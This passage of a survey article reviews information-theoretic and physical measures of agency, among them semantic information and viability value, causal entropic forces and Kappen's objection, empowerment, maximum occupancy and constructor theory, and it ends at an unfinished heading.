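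The information is valuable because it helps the agent find food it would otherwise miss, and a rough count gives an estimate of that value. Fully scrambling the information makes the agent's target random. The food starts out of reach in two cases out of five, when it is in location 1 or 5. If it is in location 1, targets 1 and 2 bring the agent close enough, but targets 3, 4 and 5 do not. If it is in location 5, only targets 4 and 5 do. The probability that the agent misses food it would otherwise have found is therefore 2/5 × 3/5, or 0.24, which is worth 24 bits at 100 bits for each death. The full calculation after five steps, which also includes the uncertainty about the agent's location, satiation and target, gives about 22.1 bits.

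| Quantity | Agent that seeks food | Agent that avoids food |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Semantic efficiency | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Viability value | 22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |
| Thermodynamic multiplier | 9.5 | −5.9 |

An agent that knew only which of the three groups contained the food would survive equally well with 1.37 bits, which would raise its multiplier to about 16. The multiplier also depends heavily on the entropy that the modeller assigns to death. Raising that entropy from 100 bits to 1,000 would make the multiplier roughly ten times as large, but the semantic information would still be 1.37 bits.

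### Information that does harm

The right-hand column of the table describes a variant in which the agent moves away from its target until it reaches the end of the row. When the food is in location 1, the agent goes to location 5 and starves. Random targets would sometimes send it toward the food, so correct information has a negative value. The same would be true for a mutant bacterium that sensed sugar and swam away from it.

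Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard this as a form of misrepresentation. Philosophers often consider the possibility of error essential to representation, and ordinary mutual information does not allow for it. But negative value differs from the usual examples of error, in which the representation itself is false, as when someone glimpses a piece of paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The food-avoiding agent's target matches the food perfectly, and its mistake is in how it uses that target. This is still the case if one describes the agent as treating food as a danger.

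### Memory and observation

Stored semantic information covers only what a system knows at the start. A bacterium mostly depends on what it senses as it swims. For this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert define observed semantic information, which replaces the initial mutual information with transfer entropy,

Σ I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t), summed over the time steps.

Each term is the information about the environment that the system's next state carries beyond what its present state already carries. The researcher keeps the starting distribution and changes the dynamics so that, at each step, the system responds only to the group φ(y_t) that contains the environment's current state. The environment responds to the system as before. Observed semantic information is the smallest total transfer entropy that leaves viability unchanged.

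Suppose food is in one of two places, and a system starts with no information about which one but acquires it in the first step. There is then no initial stored information about the food's location to scramble. If the researcher completely scrambles the transfer entropy, the system still registers one place or the other, but its reading is no better than chance, so it finds the food only half the time. By contrast, the food-seeking agent in the five-location model relies on stored information and never changes its target.

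Kolchinsky and Wolpert say a system observes something when it acquires information about it and uses that information to maintain itself. In this sense, a rock warming in the sun does not observe the weather, because it does not use information about the weather to maintain itself.

The direction of information transfer also matters. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic person's blood glucose and supplies insulin. If the device counts as part of the environment, the environment's measurements of the person help keep the person alive, as the mother's warmth keeps the kitten alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest measuring this flow of information separately, as transfer entropy from the system to the environment.

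### From semantic information to agents

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that the more semantic information a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. They also suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient.

Mutual information is symmetric, so a bacterium has exactly as much information about the surrounding liquid as the liquid has about the bacterium. The proposed measure is asymmetric because it counts only the information that affects the bacterium's viability. It also does not require anyone to identify a sensor, a membrane or an internal model, which is an advantage for systems such as molecular motors, where it is unclear which part measures and which part acts.

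The result still depends on the researcher's choice of system, timescale and starting distribution. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest letting the measure make those choices. With the system and timescale fixed, one can look for the starting distribution that gives information the greatest value,

p* = the distribution q(x₀, y₀) for which ΔV is largest.

This is the situation in which the system benefits most from the information it has. One can then repeat the search over different timescales and ways of dividing the world, and the divisions with the highest scores would identify the agents. In principle, this is the almost automatic procedure that Barandiaran and colleagues hoped for.

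Kolchinsky and Wolpert did not carry out such a search. A world of only 100 variables can be divided into system and environment in about 10³⁰ ways, so a practical method would have to rule out most of them. Their framework also keeps the division fixed over time, although a growing organism takes in matter from outside.

They also leave open which quantity the search should maximize. The food-seeking and food-avoiding agents both have 1.37 bits of semantic information, so a search that maximized semantic information would rank them equally, while one that maximized viability value would rank the food-seeking agent higher.

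## Whether semantic information picks out agents

None of the studies that apply semantic information has carried out the search for agents that Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed. Each starts with something the researchers already regard as an agent and measures how much information it needs to persist.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, simulated a forager on a plain scattered with food. The forager moves at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. When food comes within its sensing radius, R, it turns toward the food and travels straight until the food is within its reach, r. In the main runs, R was four times r, and each item of food restored a tenth of the forager's fuel capacity.

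To scramble the forager's information, the researchers turned it away from the food by a random angle of up to πη radians either way. At η = 0 the sensor is perfect, and at η = 1 the forager sets off in a random direction. Each sighting gives it a transfer entropy of

T = log₂(1/η).

Viability was the forager's expected lifetime. Sowinski and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

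A little sensor noise made almost no difference to the foragers' lifetimes, which averaged about 750 time steps, roughly 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. Beyond a certain noise level, their lifetimes dropped sharply, and foragers with a useless sensor lived only about 42 steps.

Geometry explains the threshold. A forager that heads slightly off target still passes close enough to grab the food. It starts to miss food at the edge of its range when the sine of its largest possible error exceeds r/R, so the information it needs is

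T_c = log₂ π − log₂ arcsin(r/R).

For a ratio of 0.1, arcsin(0.1) is 0.1002 radians, so the forager can be off by up to 5.7 degrees, and T_c is 1.65 + 3.32 = 4.97 bits. For the ratio of 0.25 used in the main runs, the threshold is 3.64 bits, or 14.5 degrees. The threshold stayed the same at six different speeds, and when the forager searched by random walk instead of in straight lines. One could state the whole result in degrees, without mentioning information, but bits allow comparison with systems that do not steer.

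The plateau is not quite flat, because a forager that heads slightly off target has to travel further. At the threshold for a ratio of a quarter, this shortens its lifetime by at most about 4%, by the researchers' formula. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's original definition allows no loss of viability, so every bit would be semantic. A perfect sensor supplies infinitely many bits, because an exact direction takes unlimited precision to specify. The amount of semantic information is therefore finite only if the researcher ignores some loss of viability, and its size depends on how much loss is ignored.

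### Bacteria, synthetic cells and daisies

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) explicitly set this tolerance at 10% in *Semantic Information in MC*. They simulated chemotaxis, the way bacteria swim toward food, on a 10-by-10 grid with a moving food source. The bacterium counts the nutrients in its own square and the eight around it, up to nine. If the count is zero or has fallen, it tumbles in a random direction. Otherwise it keeps going straight. It starves after 20 steps without food.

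The researchers scrambled the bacterium's information by capping how high it could count, and ran each case 20,000 times. When food was scarce, a bacterium that could count only to three was at least 90% as likely to be alive after 200 steps as one that could count to nine. With two or three times as much food, it had to count to four to reach that 90%, because a lower cap made rich and very rich places look the same. A simulated control bacterium that stayed where it was and ate whatever appeared there did worse than all the mobile ones. The researchers tried only ten caps, a small sample of the possible ways to scramble the information, so the bacterium may need even less information than this.

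Ruzzante and colleagues had already applied the framework to synthetic cells, cell-like compartments that researchers assemble from molecules. Brand and colleagues object that this work left out the continuing exchange of information between a cell and its surroundings.

In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) treated a planet's plant life as the agent. They extended Daisy World, a simple model by Andrew Watson and James Lovelock of how life might regulate a climate. Black daisies warm the planet by absorbing sunlight, while white ones cool it by reflecting sunlight. As the star brightens, white daisies replace black ones and the temperature stays near the daisies' optimum. In the new version, the star also flickers at random. The environment consists of the temperature and the starlight, and viability is the share of the habitable land that daisies cover.

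The researchers ran 51,200 simulations of 500 planets each, varying the star's average brightness and the range of temperatures that daisies tolerate. Most simulations fell into two clusters, one with high coverage and high mutual information between daisies and environment, and one with little of either. Coverage rose sharply at about 2.5 bits of mutual information and again at about 3.5 bits. The researchers suggest that a biosphere may need the higher amount to establish itself and the lower amount to persist. They warn that the exact figures depend on how they divided continuous quantities into bins. Each simulation supplied at most 500 samples for a grid of about 390,000 cells.

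More seriously, they left out the scrambling step because it would have taken too much computation. Without it, the link between coverage and information may be poor evidence of what the daisies need. If the daisies have died out, their numbers no longer vary and cannot carry information about anything, so low coverage and low information go together automatically. Because they skipped this step, the researchers do not claim to have found a strict semantic threshold, but Bartlett and colleagues cite the model as an example of one.

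All of these results come from simulations. Bartlett and colleagues describe several possible laboratory experiments but report no results from them. One would use self-copying molecules, of a kind chemists have already made, in a reactor steadily supplied with ingredients. Weak green light would favour some of the molecules and strong orange light others. Between periods of growth, the mixture would drift back toward equilibrium. If it kept a trace of the last light, and the next light tended to be the same, it would begin the next period of growth with a head start. An experimenter could scramble this information by shuffling the order of the lights while keeping each as common as before.

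Another proposal is to apply an increasingly complex pattern of voltages to a chemical garden, a mineral growth in solution, and see whether its internal activity becomes more complex as the pattern does. If it did, that would show that the garden had acquired information about the voltages. To show that the information was semantic, researchers would also have to find that it made the garden last longer.

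### Who chooses what counts as surviving

Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the scientist choose the viability function, whereas Bartlett and colleagues say it emerges from the dynamics. In the forager study, Kolchinsky and co-authors likewise call viability endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system itself.

These statements are compatible if the scientist chooses the function and the system's dynamics then determine the function's value. Sowinski and colleagues chose lifetime, and the simulation determined how long each forager lived. But a utility function works the same way, since an economist chooses it and the market determines how well the trader does.

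Kolchinsky and Wolpert had a better reason for treating viability differently. They wanted one function to apply to every physical system, a requirement the later studies dropped.

| Model | Viability | What the researchers scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with five locations | Negative entropy | Its stored information about the food |
| Forager | Expected lifetime | The direction of the food |
| Bacterium | Share still alive | How many nutrients it can count |
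| Exo-Daisy World | Share of habitable land covered | Nothing |

One could measure the lifetime of a rock, but not the share of habitable land that it covers.

The later studies had good reason to abandon negative entropy. It does not show whether a system is still the same system, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert's comparison of a human with a rhinoceros shows, or even whether the system still works. A bacterium in liquid nitrogen has less entropy than one swimming in broth, so by this measure freezing it is an improvement. Memory also lowers negative entropy, because a system that carries n bits of information about its environment must have at least n bits of entropy. If two birds are equally healthy, the one that remembers more hiding places therefore scores lower.

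The usual reply replaces low entropy with a viability set, the states in which a system can still maintain itself. The measure is usable because a biologist can check whether a bacterium still grows and divides without listing all of these states. Checking this way also builds the biologist's idea of a living bacterium into the measure from the start.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert hope that the set can be derived from a system's dynamics instead. Those dynamics may include an attractor, a region of states that the system tends to enter and then stay in. Death is such a region for the forager, which can never move again once its tank is empty. An investigator could identify death this way without knowing any biology only if every system had exactly one region of no return. A tadpole that has become a frog cannot turn back either, so an investigator still has to decide which irreversible changes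 count as death.

### A flame that knows where its wick is

The starting distribution matters even more than the viability function. Hurricanes gain little from information in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's thought experiment partly because the starting distribution never places a hurricane over cold sea. Another reason is that the hurricane has to last only an hour, while the bird it is compared with has to last a year.

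Other distributions give different answers. Suppose a room is full of burning candles lit at different times, so that their flames are at 16 equally common heights, a centimetre apart. The system is the flame, the environment is the candle, and viability is the chance that the flame is still burning a minute later. Each flame is at the height of its wick, so flame and candle share 4 bits of mutual information. Scrambling removes this information by pairing each flame with a random candle. Fifteen flames in 16 are then in the air above a short candle or inside the wax of a tall one, and they go out. If a flame has to be at exactly the right height to survive, all 4 bits are semantic.

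Leaving height out of the flame's description would avoid this result, but the definition doesn't require that, and Brand and colleagues describe the state of their bacterium by its position alone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's proposal to look for the distribution that gives information the most value would make the problem worse, because it would favour distributions like the flame's. For a hurricane, it would favour one in which each storm sits over the only warm water in its region.

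Nobody has tried this on the cases that matter most. Sowinski and colleagues end the forager study by observing that hurricanes and cells are both far from equilibrium, but only cells count as agents. They did not apply the same procedure to a hurricane, leaving that comparison to future work.

Searching over divisions of the world is also impractical for large systems. Exo-Daisy World has four variables, which allow 14 divisions into agent and environment, and the researchers analysed the one they considered most natural. In the forager study, a full set of simulations took about 8,000 hours of processor time, even with the environment simplified to the nearest item of food. A world of 30 variables has about a billion divisions. At 8,000 hours per division, testing them all would take a million processors nearly a thousand years.

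A practical search would have to start from a short list of candidates, such as objects with a visible boundary. That may be sensible for bacteria, but it would help less with systems where an automatic procedure would be most useful, such as a chemical mixture in which nobody knows whether there are any individuals.

### Salmon and bees

The right boundary and plenty of computing power would not remove the measure's assumption that a system's goal is to survive. But Pacific salmon stop feeding when they return to their rivers to spawn, and die soon afterwards. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves its sting behind and dies.

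Suppose one bee in a hundred faces a bear on a given day, and each of these bees stings it and dies. Scrambling matches bees that are ready to sting with random surroundings, so only one bee in 10,000 is both ready to sting and facing a bear, and more bees survive the day. The bees' information about bears therefore has negative viability value, like the information of the agent that ran away from its food. But that agent starved by mistake, whereas the bee did what it set out to do.

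A defender can redraw the system's boundary. If the system is the colony, the information has positive value because the sting protects the honey and the young. For the salmon, the system could be its line of descendants. Viability then comes close to evolutionary fitness, which one can calculate from the expected number of descendants without referring to the past. Bartlett and colleagues already treat information that speeds up a population's growth as a special kind of semantic information.

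This is a reasonable way to explain why bees sting. But as a definition of an agent, it oddly implies that the bee is no longer the agent, even though the bee finds the bear and aims the sting. It also doesn't help with someone who risks drowning to save a stranger, because no larger system whose survival depends on the rescue is obviously the rescuer.

### Measures without viability

One response is to stop requiring that information help anything survive. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, gives the example of the Buddha, whose teachings changed the world but probably made little difference to how long he lived or how many descendants he had. Bartlett's measure compares the future of the whole world with and without the information:

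χ = D(p, p̂) / Ω.

Here p is the probability distribution over the world's states after a chosen time, p̂ is the distribution at that time if some of the information is scrambled first, and Ω is the number of bits scrambled. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap.

Bartlett offers thought experiments but no computed case, and simple calculations show that the measure can score a coin far above a virus. Because D cannot exceed 1 bit, scrambling n bits can never score more than 1/n. The virus that causes covid-19, another of Bartlett's examples, has a genome of about 30,000 bases at two bits each, so scrambling the whole genome can score at most 0.000017. A coin lying heads up on a table scores 0.31 if someone randomizes which side is up, since whichever side is up will still be up an hour later. The measure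 registers that the future is different but doesn't distinguish a pandemic from a change in how a coin lies.

Even a corrected version would measure influence rather than agency. A loose stone above a village has a great deal of influence but is not an agent. Bartlett also leaves the investigator to choose the timescale and which information to scramble, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert did.

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, replace survival with a stated task. A controller faces an unpredictable challenge of two kinds and has to give the matching response. Information passes from the challenge to a sensor, from there to an action, and from the action to the response. If the controller makes errors at a rate ε below one half, they prove that each of these links must carry at least

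1 − h(ε) bits,

where h(ε) is the Shannon entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The proof assumes that no other route connects the challenge to the response, and that no fixed response would succeed more than half the time.

In their example, a controller with noisy links succeeds 78.8% of the time. For that success rate, the theorem requires at least 0.25 bits per link, and the links carry 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits. A second controller has identical links but does the opposite of what its sensor indicates. It carries the same amounts of information but succeeds only 21.2% of the time, so no measure based only on these amounts could distinguish the two controllers.

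The researchers also tested how common such information exchange is in systems without any task. They used cellular automata, rows of binary cells that update by a fixed local rule. Ten cells formed the system and 200 its environment, with a separate rule for each. They flipped single cells and recorded whether the effects crossed the boundary and whether they lasted inside the system. In 1,625 of 2,000 pairs of rules, effects lasted inside the system and also crossed the boundary in at least one direction. So a system can easily exchange information with its surroundings and retain some of it without regulating anything.

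For living things, LuValle and colleagues propose comparing survival when an information channel is intact with survival when an experimenter has disrupted it. The experimenter would have to check that the disruption blocked information and did not simply injure the organism, which is a useful precaution. But the resulting quantity is very close to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability value, so when the researchers move from an assigned task to an organism, they are again relying on viability. They have not run this test, and they do not classify any living system.

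Unlike these rivals, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure connects information to a consequence for the system that has it, by measuring how far the system's persistence depends on that information. For a bacterium, this may be close to detecting a goal, since its swimming mainly helps it find food. A thermostat uses its readings to hold the room at 20 degrees, but they have almost no viability value, because it would last about as long if it received last week's temperatures instead of today's.

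## Causal entropic forces: keeping future options open

Some researchers look at how many futures a system has open to it and leave survival out of the definition. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed that adaptive behaviour could come from a force that pushes a system toward states with a greater variety of possible futures.

### From arrangements to futures

Physicists already know of forces that arise from entropy. A rubber band consists of long, flexible molecules. Imagine one as a chain of ten links, each pointing left or right. Only one arrangement stretches the chain fully to the right, while 252 arrangements bring its two ends together. Heat keeps shaking the links, so a stretched chain tends to shrink, and anyone holding its ends feels a pull. This entropic force is

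F = T ∇S,

where T is the temperature, S is the entropy of the arrangements available at a given length, and ∇S is the rate at which that entropy changes with length.

Wissner-Gross and Freer replace arrangements with paths. A path is everything the system does over a period τ, called the horizon. The causal path entropy of a present state x₀ is the entropy of all the paths that could start there:

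S_c(x₀, τ) = −k Σ P(path | x₀) ln P(path | x₀).

For continuous motion, the sum becomes an integral. The causal entropic force is then

F = T_c ∇S_c.

T_c, the causal path temperature, sets the strength of the force. Like τ, it is a number that the modeller chooses.

Suppose a game piece on a row of five squares moves left or right at random, except that from an end square it can only move inward. With a horizon of two steps, a piece in the middle has four equally likely paths, or 2 bits of path entropy. A piece on the second square has 1.5 bits and a piece on an end square has 1 bit, so the force points toward the middle. With a horizon of one step, the second square and the middle both have 1 bit, so the force no longer pushes a piece from the second square to the middle.

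For mechanical systems shaken by heat at temperature T_r, Wissner-Gross and Freer derive a more practical form:

F = (2T_c/T_r) × average of [first random push × −ln P(path)].

The average gives more weight to the first push of a possible future if the whole path is improbable. From the second square, a step to the left leads to a single path with probability 1/2, while a step to the right leads to two paths with probability 1/4 each. The rightward step therefore gets twice the weight. A computer can estimate the average by simulating many random futures from the present state.

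### Four simulations

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simplest simulation, a causal entropic force pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, the point farthest from the walls.

The next example had a cart with a pole hinged to it, hanging down. The force acted only on the cart, but it swung the pole up and kept it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little additional energy. The pole swung up and stayed balanced only when the horizon was longer than the time the pole takes to fall through a semicircle and the energy kT_c was greater than the energy needed to lift it.

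The third was a puzzle based on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal. One small disc lay outside a tube too narrow for the large disc, and a second lay inside the tube. Under the force, the large disc knocked the first small disc into the tube, where it hit the second and released it. The large disc could then push the released disc around.

The last puzzle was about cooperation. Two discs in separate compartments could each push down on a handle. A string joined the handles and supported a third disc that neither could reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pushing together worked much better than pushing alone, and started the two discs in unequal positions so that they would have to coordinate. A separate causal entropic force acted on each. The two discs lined up, pushed down together and brought the third within reach.

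The calculation used the exact rules of each simulated world. It also counted the possible movements of every object, including the trapped disc, so freeing that disc was an obvious way to increase the variety of futures. A commenter in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that people watched where the discs went and only then labelled them a hand, a tool and a piece of food. The objection is a little unfair, since the puzzles copied real animal tests. But a chimpanzee in such a test is trying to get food, and the disc that takes its place has no use for what it releases.

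### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the force, as defined, is zero in these simulations. We can see why by changing the game slightly, so that a move off the end of the row leaves the piece where it is. A piece on an end square then has two equally likely outcomes at each step, like a piece on any other square. Two steps give 2 bits of path entropy from every square, so there is no force.

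The general argument concerns systems that move in small steps:

new state = old state + f(old state) + noise.

The function f contains all the ordinary forces, such as gravity.

1. If the next state depends only on the present one, the path entropy is the sum of the average entropies of the individual steps.
2. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance ν, the entropy of one step is ½ ln(2πeν). The ordinary forces shift the curve without changing its width, so f does not appear.
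3. If ν is the same in every state, every step adds the same amount of entropy, wherever the system is.
4. The path entropy is therefore the same from every starting point, its gradient is zero, and so is the force.

The averaging formula gives the same answer, because equally strong pushes to the left and right lead to equally probable paths, so the pushes cancel in the average. A balanced pole may respond much more to small pushes than a hanging one, but in both cases each sequence of pushes produces exactly one path.

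All four simulations have noise of constant strength, so on this argument the definition explains none of them as described. Walls could make a difference if they absorbed the particle, but Kappen points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer's walls are elastic, and he treats each bounce as the mirror image of a path that hit nothing. This reply depends on the paths including momentum, as Wissner-Gross and Freer's do. If the paths included only positions, the path of a particle that bounced off a wall could merge with the path of one that never touched it, and the entropy near the wall would fall.

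Kappen considers two possible rescues. One is that some variables are hidden, so the visible ones no longer depend only on their own present values, and step 1 fails. This might save the results for the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not those for the box or the pole, where nothing is hidden. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention needing hidden variables, and they say they measure the diversity of paths over all of the system's degrees of freedom.

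The other rescue is to let the time steps shrink to zero. The path entropy then becomes infinite, but one can instead measure how far the system's paths differ from those of a reference process:

K(x₀) = Σ P(path | x₀) ln [P(path | x₀) / P₀(path | x₀)].

This quantity can vary with the starting point, so its gradient could supply a force. But the force would depend on the reference process P₀, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify. The simulated pole swung up, so something in the calculation must have favoured the upright position. If Kappen is right, readers cannot identify it from the published definition.

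### What would apply the force

A stretched rubber band pulls back because heat moves its molecules through one arrangement after another, so nothing has to calculate the force. A causal entropic force depends on possible future paths, most of which the system never takes. Those paths cannot physically produce the force, so something has to calculate it.

Ordinary matter does not behave as though such a force existed. A speck of dust drifting in a sealed box shows no tendency to move to the centre, and a pendulum hanging in warm air doesn't swing up and balance. The causal temperature, T_c, is also not the temperature of anything. Lifting a uniform one-metre pole of 100 grams from hanging to upright takes about 1 joule, so kT_c exceeds that energy only if T_c is above 7 × 10²² kelvin.

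Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, accepts that real particles do not obviously follow the rule, but defends it as part of a long tradition in which physicists ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different law. He is less impressed by a promotional video in which Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, claimed with little evidence that its software could make money trading stocks. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) offers another reading, in which the principle is an assertion about our knowledge of a system's future path. This resembles Dewar's later view of maximum entropy production as a method of inference, and neither view involves a physical force that pushes the system.

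Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of their world. An animal or a robot could plausibly do this, but a system that can learn a model, simulate futures with it and act on the results already has most of what a physical account of agency should explain.

### Empowerment

Computer scientists had been working on a similar idea for some years. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes it as

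empowerment = max I(A; O),

where A is a sequence of actions, O is the observation at the end of it, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. Since I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A), an agent has high empowerment if it can bring about many different observations and can predict which one each sequence will produce.

If the game piece can move left, move right or stay, and always does what its player chooses, it can reach all five squares in two moves from the middle, so its empowerment there is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. From an end square, it can reach only three, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. Without noise, the causal entropic force would vanish, but empowerment would still be higher in the middle. If every move instead had a random result, path entropy would be high and empowerment would be zero.

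One participant in the LessWrong discussion, whose group had worked with Polani, called empowerment and causal entropic forcing essentially identical. They are closely related. Kiefer cites a proof that a generalized form of empowerment, in which the agent acts only at the first step, corresponds to a version of causal entropic forcing. But empowerment measures control, while path entropy also rises with noise that nobody controls.

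### Maximum occupancy

An agent that seeks empowerment may find a good position and stay there. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, wanted an objective that would also produce varied behaviour. Their maximum occupancy principle says that an agent in state s chooses its actions to maximize

V(s) = expected sum over t of γᵗ [α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t)].

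H(A|s_t) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at time t, and H(S′|s_t, a_t) is the entropy of the state that follows. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes the distant future count for less. The agent receives no reward for food, points or survival.

In most of the experiments β is 0, so only the variety of the agent's own actions counts. If α is 1 and each action has one certain result, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(γV), where V is the value of the state it leads to. A dead agent has only one action, staying put, so the value of being dead is zero. An agent that always has nine safe actions gains ln 9, or about 2.2, at every step, which adds up to about 22 if γ is 0.9. An action that leads to such a life is therefore about 400 million times as likely as one that leads to death, so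 the agent acts almost deterministically when it is in danger, even though it acts randomly when it is safe.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first placed an agent in a grid of four rooms with food in the corners. Each step used energy, and the agent died if it ran out. It wandered through all four rooms but went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, and a random walker soon died.

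In another grid, a simulated mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. It lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran for the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. A cart and pole that "died" if the pole tipped more than 36 degrees kept swaying from side to side, while an empowerment-seeking version held the pole nearly upright. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward for doing so.

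Raising β makes the agent value unpredictable results too. In one experiment, the agent could open and close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with β = 0, but nearly all the time with β = 1, because a free pet made the next state harder to predict. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would presumably do the same for an inanimate object that moved unpredictably.

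The choice of reference process matters here, as it did in Kappen's comment. If the agent measured the entropy of its actions relative to a uniformly random choice, a state with nine actions would have no advantage over a state with one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that such an agent would move at random, even next to a deadly square.

### Why these agents avoid death

The principle has no explicit survival goal, but the modellers assume that death ends all variety. Kiefer objects that in a more realistic physical model, death breaks down the boundary between an agent and its surroundings and so raises entropy. An agent that maximized the entropy of everything might then favour death. The objection is weaker when β = 0, because only the variety of actions counts and a dead agent performs none. But this works only because the modeller has already separated the agent's actions from all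 other events. A physical account of agency would have to explain that separation.

Kiefer concludes that maximum occupancy relies on a hidden constraint, whereas active inference makes its constraint explicit. Active inference is a theory of action derived from Friston's free energy principle. Its agents choose actions they expect to bring preferred observations and reduce uncertainty. Kiefer also points out that in earlier comparisons favouring maximum occupancy, the agents could see everything, so seeking information could not help them.

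Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared an active inference agent with an occupancy agent in a setting with hidden information. Two opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid sometimes contained food, and an agent could find out whether a corner had any only by going there. The active inference agent had no preferences except to avoid running out of energy. It mostly stayed near one corner, where it could eat and keep its information up to date. The occupancy agent travelled between the corners when it had plenty of energy and headed for food when it had little.

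The active inference agent has an adjustable setting for how randomly it acts. At the setting where the two agents acted about equally randomly and had comparable lifespans, the occupancy agent travelled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. This shows that maximum occupancy produces wider exploration in this small world, but it doesn't show that animals follow this principle. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more widely where there are more things to be uncertain about.

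### Options as a means and as an end

Agents with ordinary goals often keep their options open too. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most possible reward functions tends to keep more options available. Suppose one door leads to a single final outcome and another leads to a choice of three. If the values of all four outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four, so most goals favour that door.

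In Turner and colleagues' theorem, options are useful because the agent may want one of them, which it eventually picks. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's systems, keeping options open is itself the goal, so there is never a reason to use them up. A chess program forces checkmate as soon as it can, even though this ends the game. A program that maximized the variety of future positions would avoid winning as well as losing, because either would leave no further positions. Similarly, a carpenter who glues a chair together gives up almost everything else the wood could have become.

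A test for agency based on keeping options open would therefore miss agents that finish what they start, and it could count things that are not agents. A marble in a bowl settles at the point farthest from the rim, just as the particle settled at the centre of its box, but the marble's motion can be explained without mentioning its future. Complicated group behaviour can also arise without foresight. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) simulated random walkers that do not look ahead and that stop while they are touching at least two others. They gather into long chains that can stretch across the whole grid.

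Entropica's objective is always to capture as many future histories as possible, and only the behaviour that achieves it changes with the surroundings, although Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that Entropica "self-determines what its own objective is". A fixed objective is useful for building agents, because an engineer can get a robot to walk without working out a reward for walking. But it does not help an investigator identify an existing system's goal. A bacterium that swims toward sugar gains both food and a wider range of futures, and applying the principle means assuming that the bacterium's goal is the wider range of futures.

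## Constructor theory: knowledge as information that keeps itself in existence

Empowerment and maximum occupancy depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) proposes that all the laws of physics should state which transformations of physical systems are possible, which are impossible, and why. He and the physicist Chiara Marletto have used this framework to define information and knowledge.

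Physicists usually start from an initial state and use laws of motion to work out what follows. For a supposed perpetual motion machine, this method might show that it will stop because an axle exerts too little torque on a wheel. The conservation of energy rules out every such machine, whatever its design. Both explanations are true, but an inventor who knew only the first might keep changing the axle.

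### Constructors and tasks

A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation without any net change in its ability to cause it again. Catalysts, heat engines, car factories and living cells are all approximate constructors. Deutsch calls the things they transform "substrates". A machine whose battery dies on the hundredth run is not a constructor, because that run leaves it unable to repeat the task. It was therefore not a constructor after the 99th run either, and by the same reasoning it never was one. The machine without its battery can still be a constructor if charged batteries count as substrates.

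A task is a list of inputs and permitted outputs,

T = {x₁ → y₁, x₂ → y₂, …},

with no mention of what performs it. Real constructors all make errors and wear out. Deutsch therefore calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it and how well that thing could keep its ability to do so.

Constructors need not be agents. A candle flame is roughly a constructor, since it can light another candle and then a third, if wax and oxygen count as substrates.

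### Information without probability

Deutsch and Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Information*, define information by two tasks. Take a set S of attributes that an object can have, such as heads and tails for a coin. The object can carry information if it is possible to rearrange the attributes in every way,

{x → Π(x)} for every permutation Π of S,

and to copy each of them onto a second object that starts in a standard state x₀,

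{(x, x₀) → (x, x)} for every x in S.

An ordinary coin qualifies because someone can turn it over or set another coin to match it, but a two-headed coin doesn't because it can only show heads.

Shannon's theory assumes that a receiver can already tell the possible messages apart. Deutsch and Marletto define states as distinguishable if each can be turned into a different attribute of something that carries information. They measure capacity as the logarithm of the largest number of attributes that can be both permuted in every way and copied. For the order of a deck of cards, this is 226 bits, whether or not anyone knows the order. Some sets of quantum states can be permuted in every way but not copied perfectly.

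### Why accurate reproduction needs a recipe

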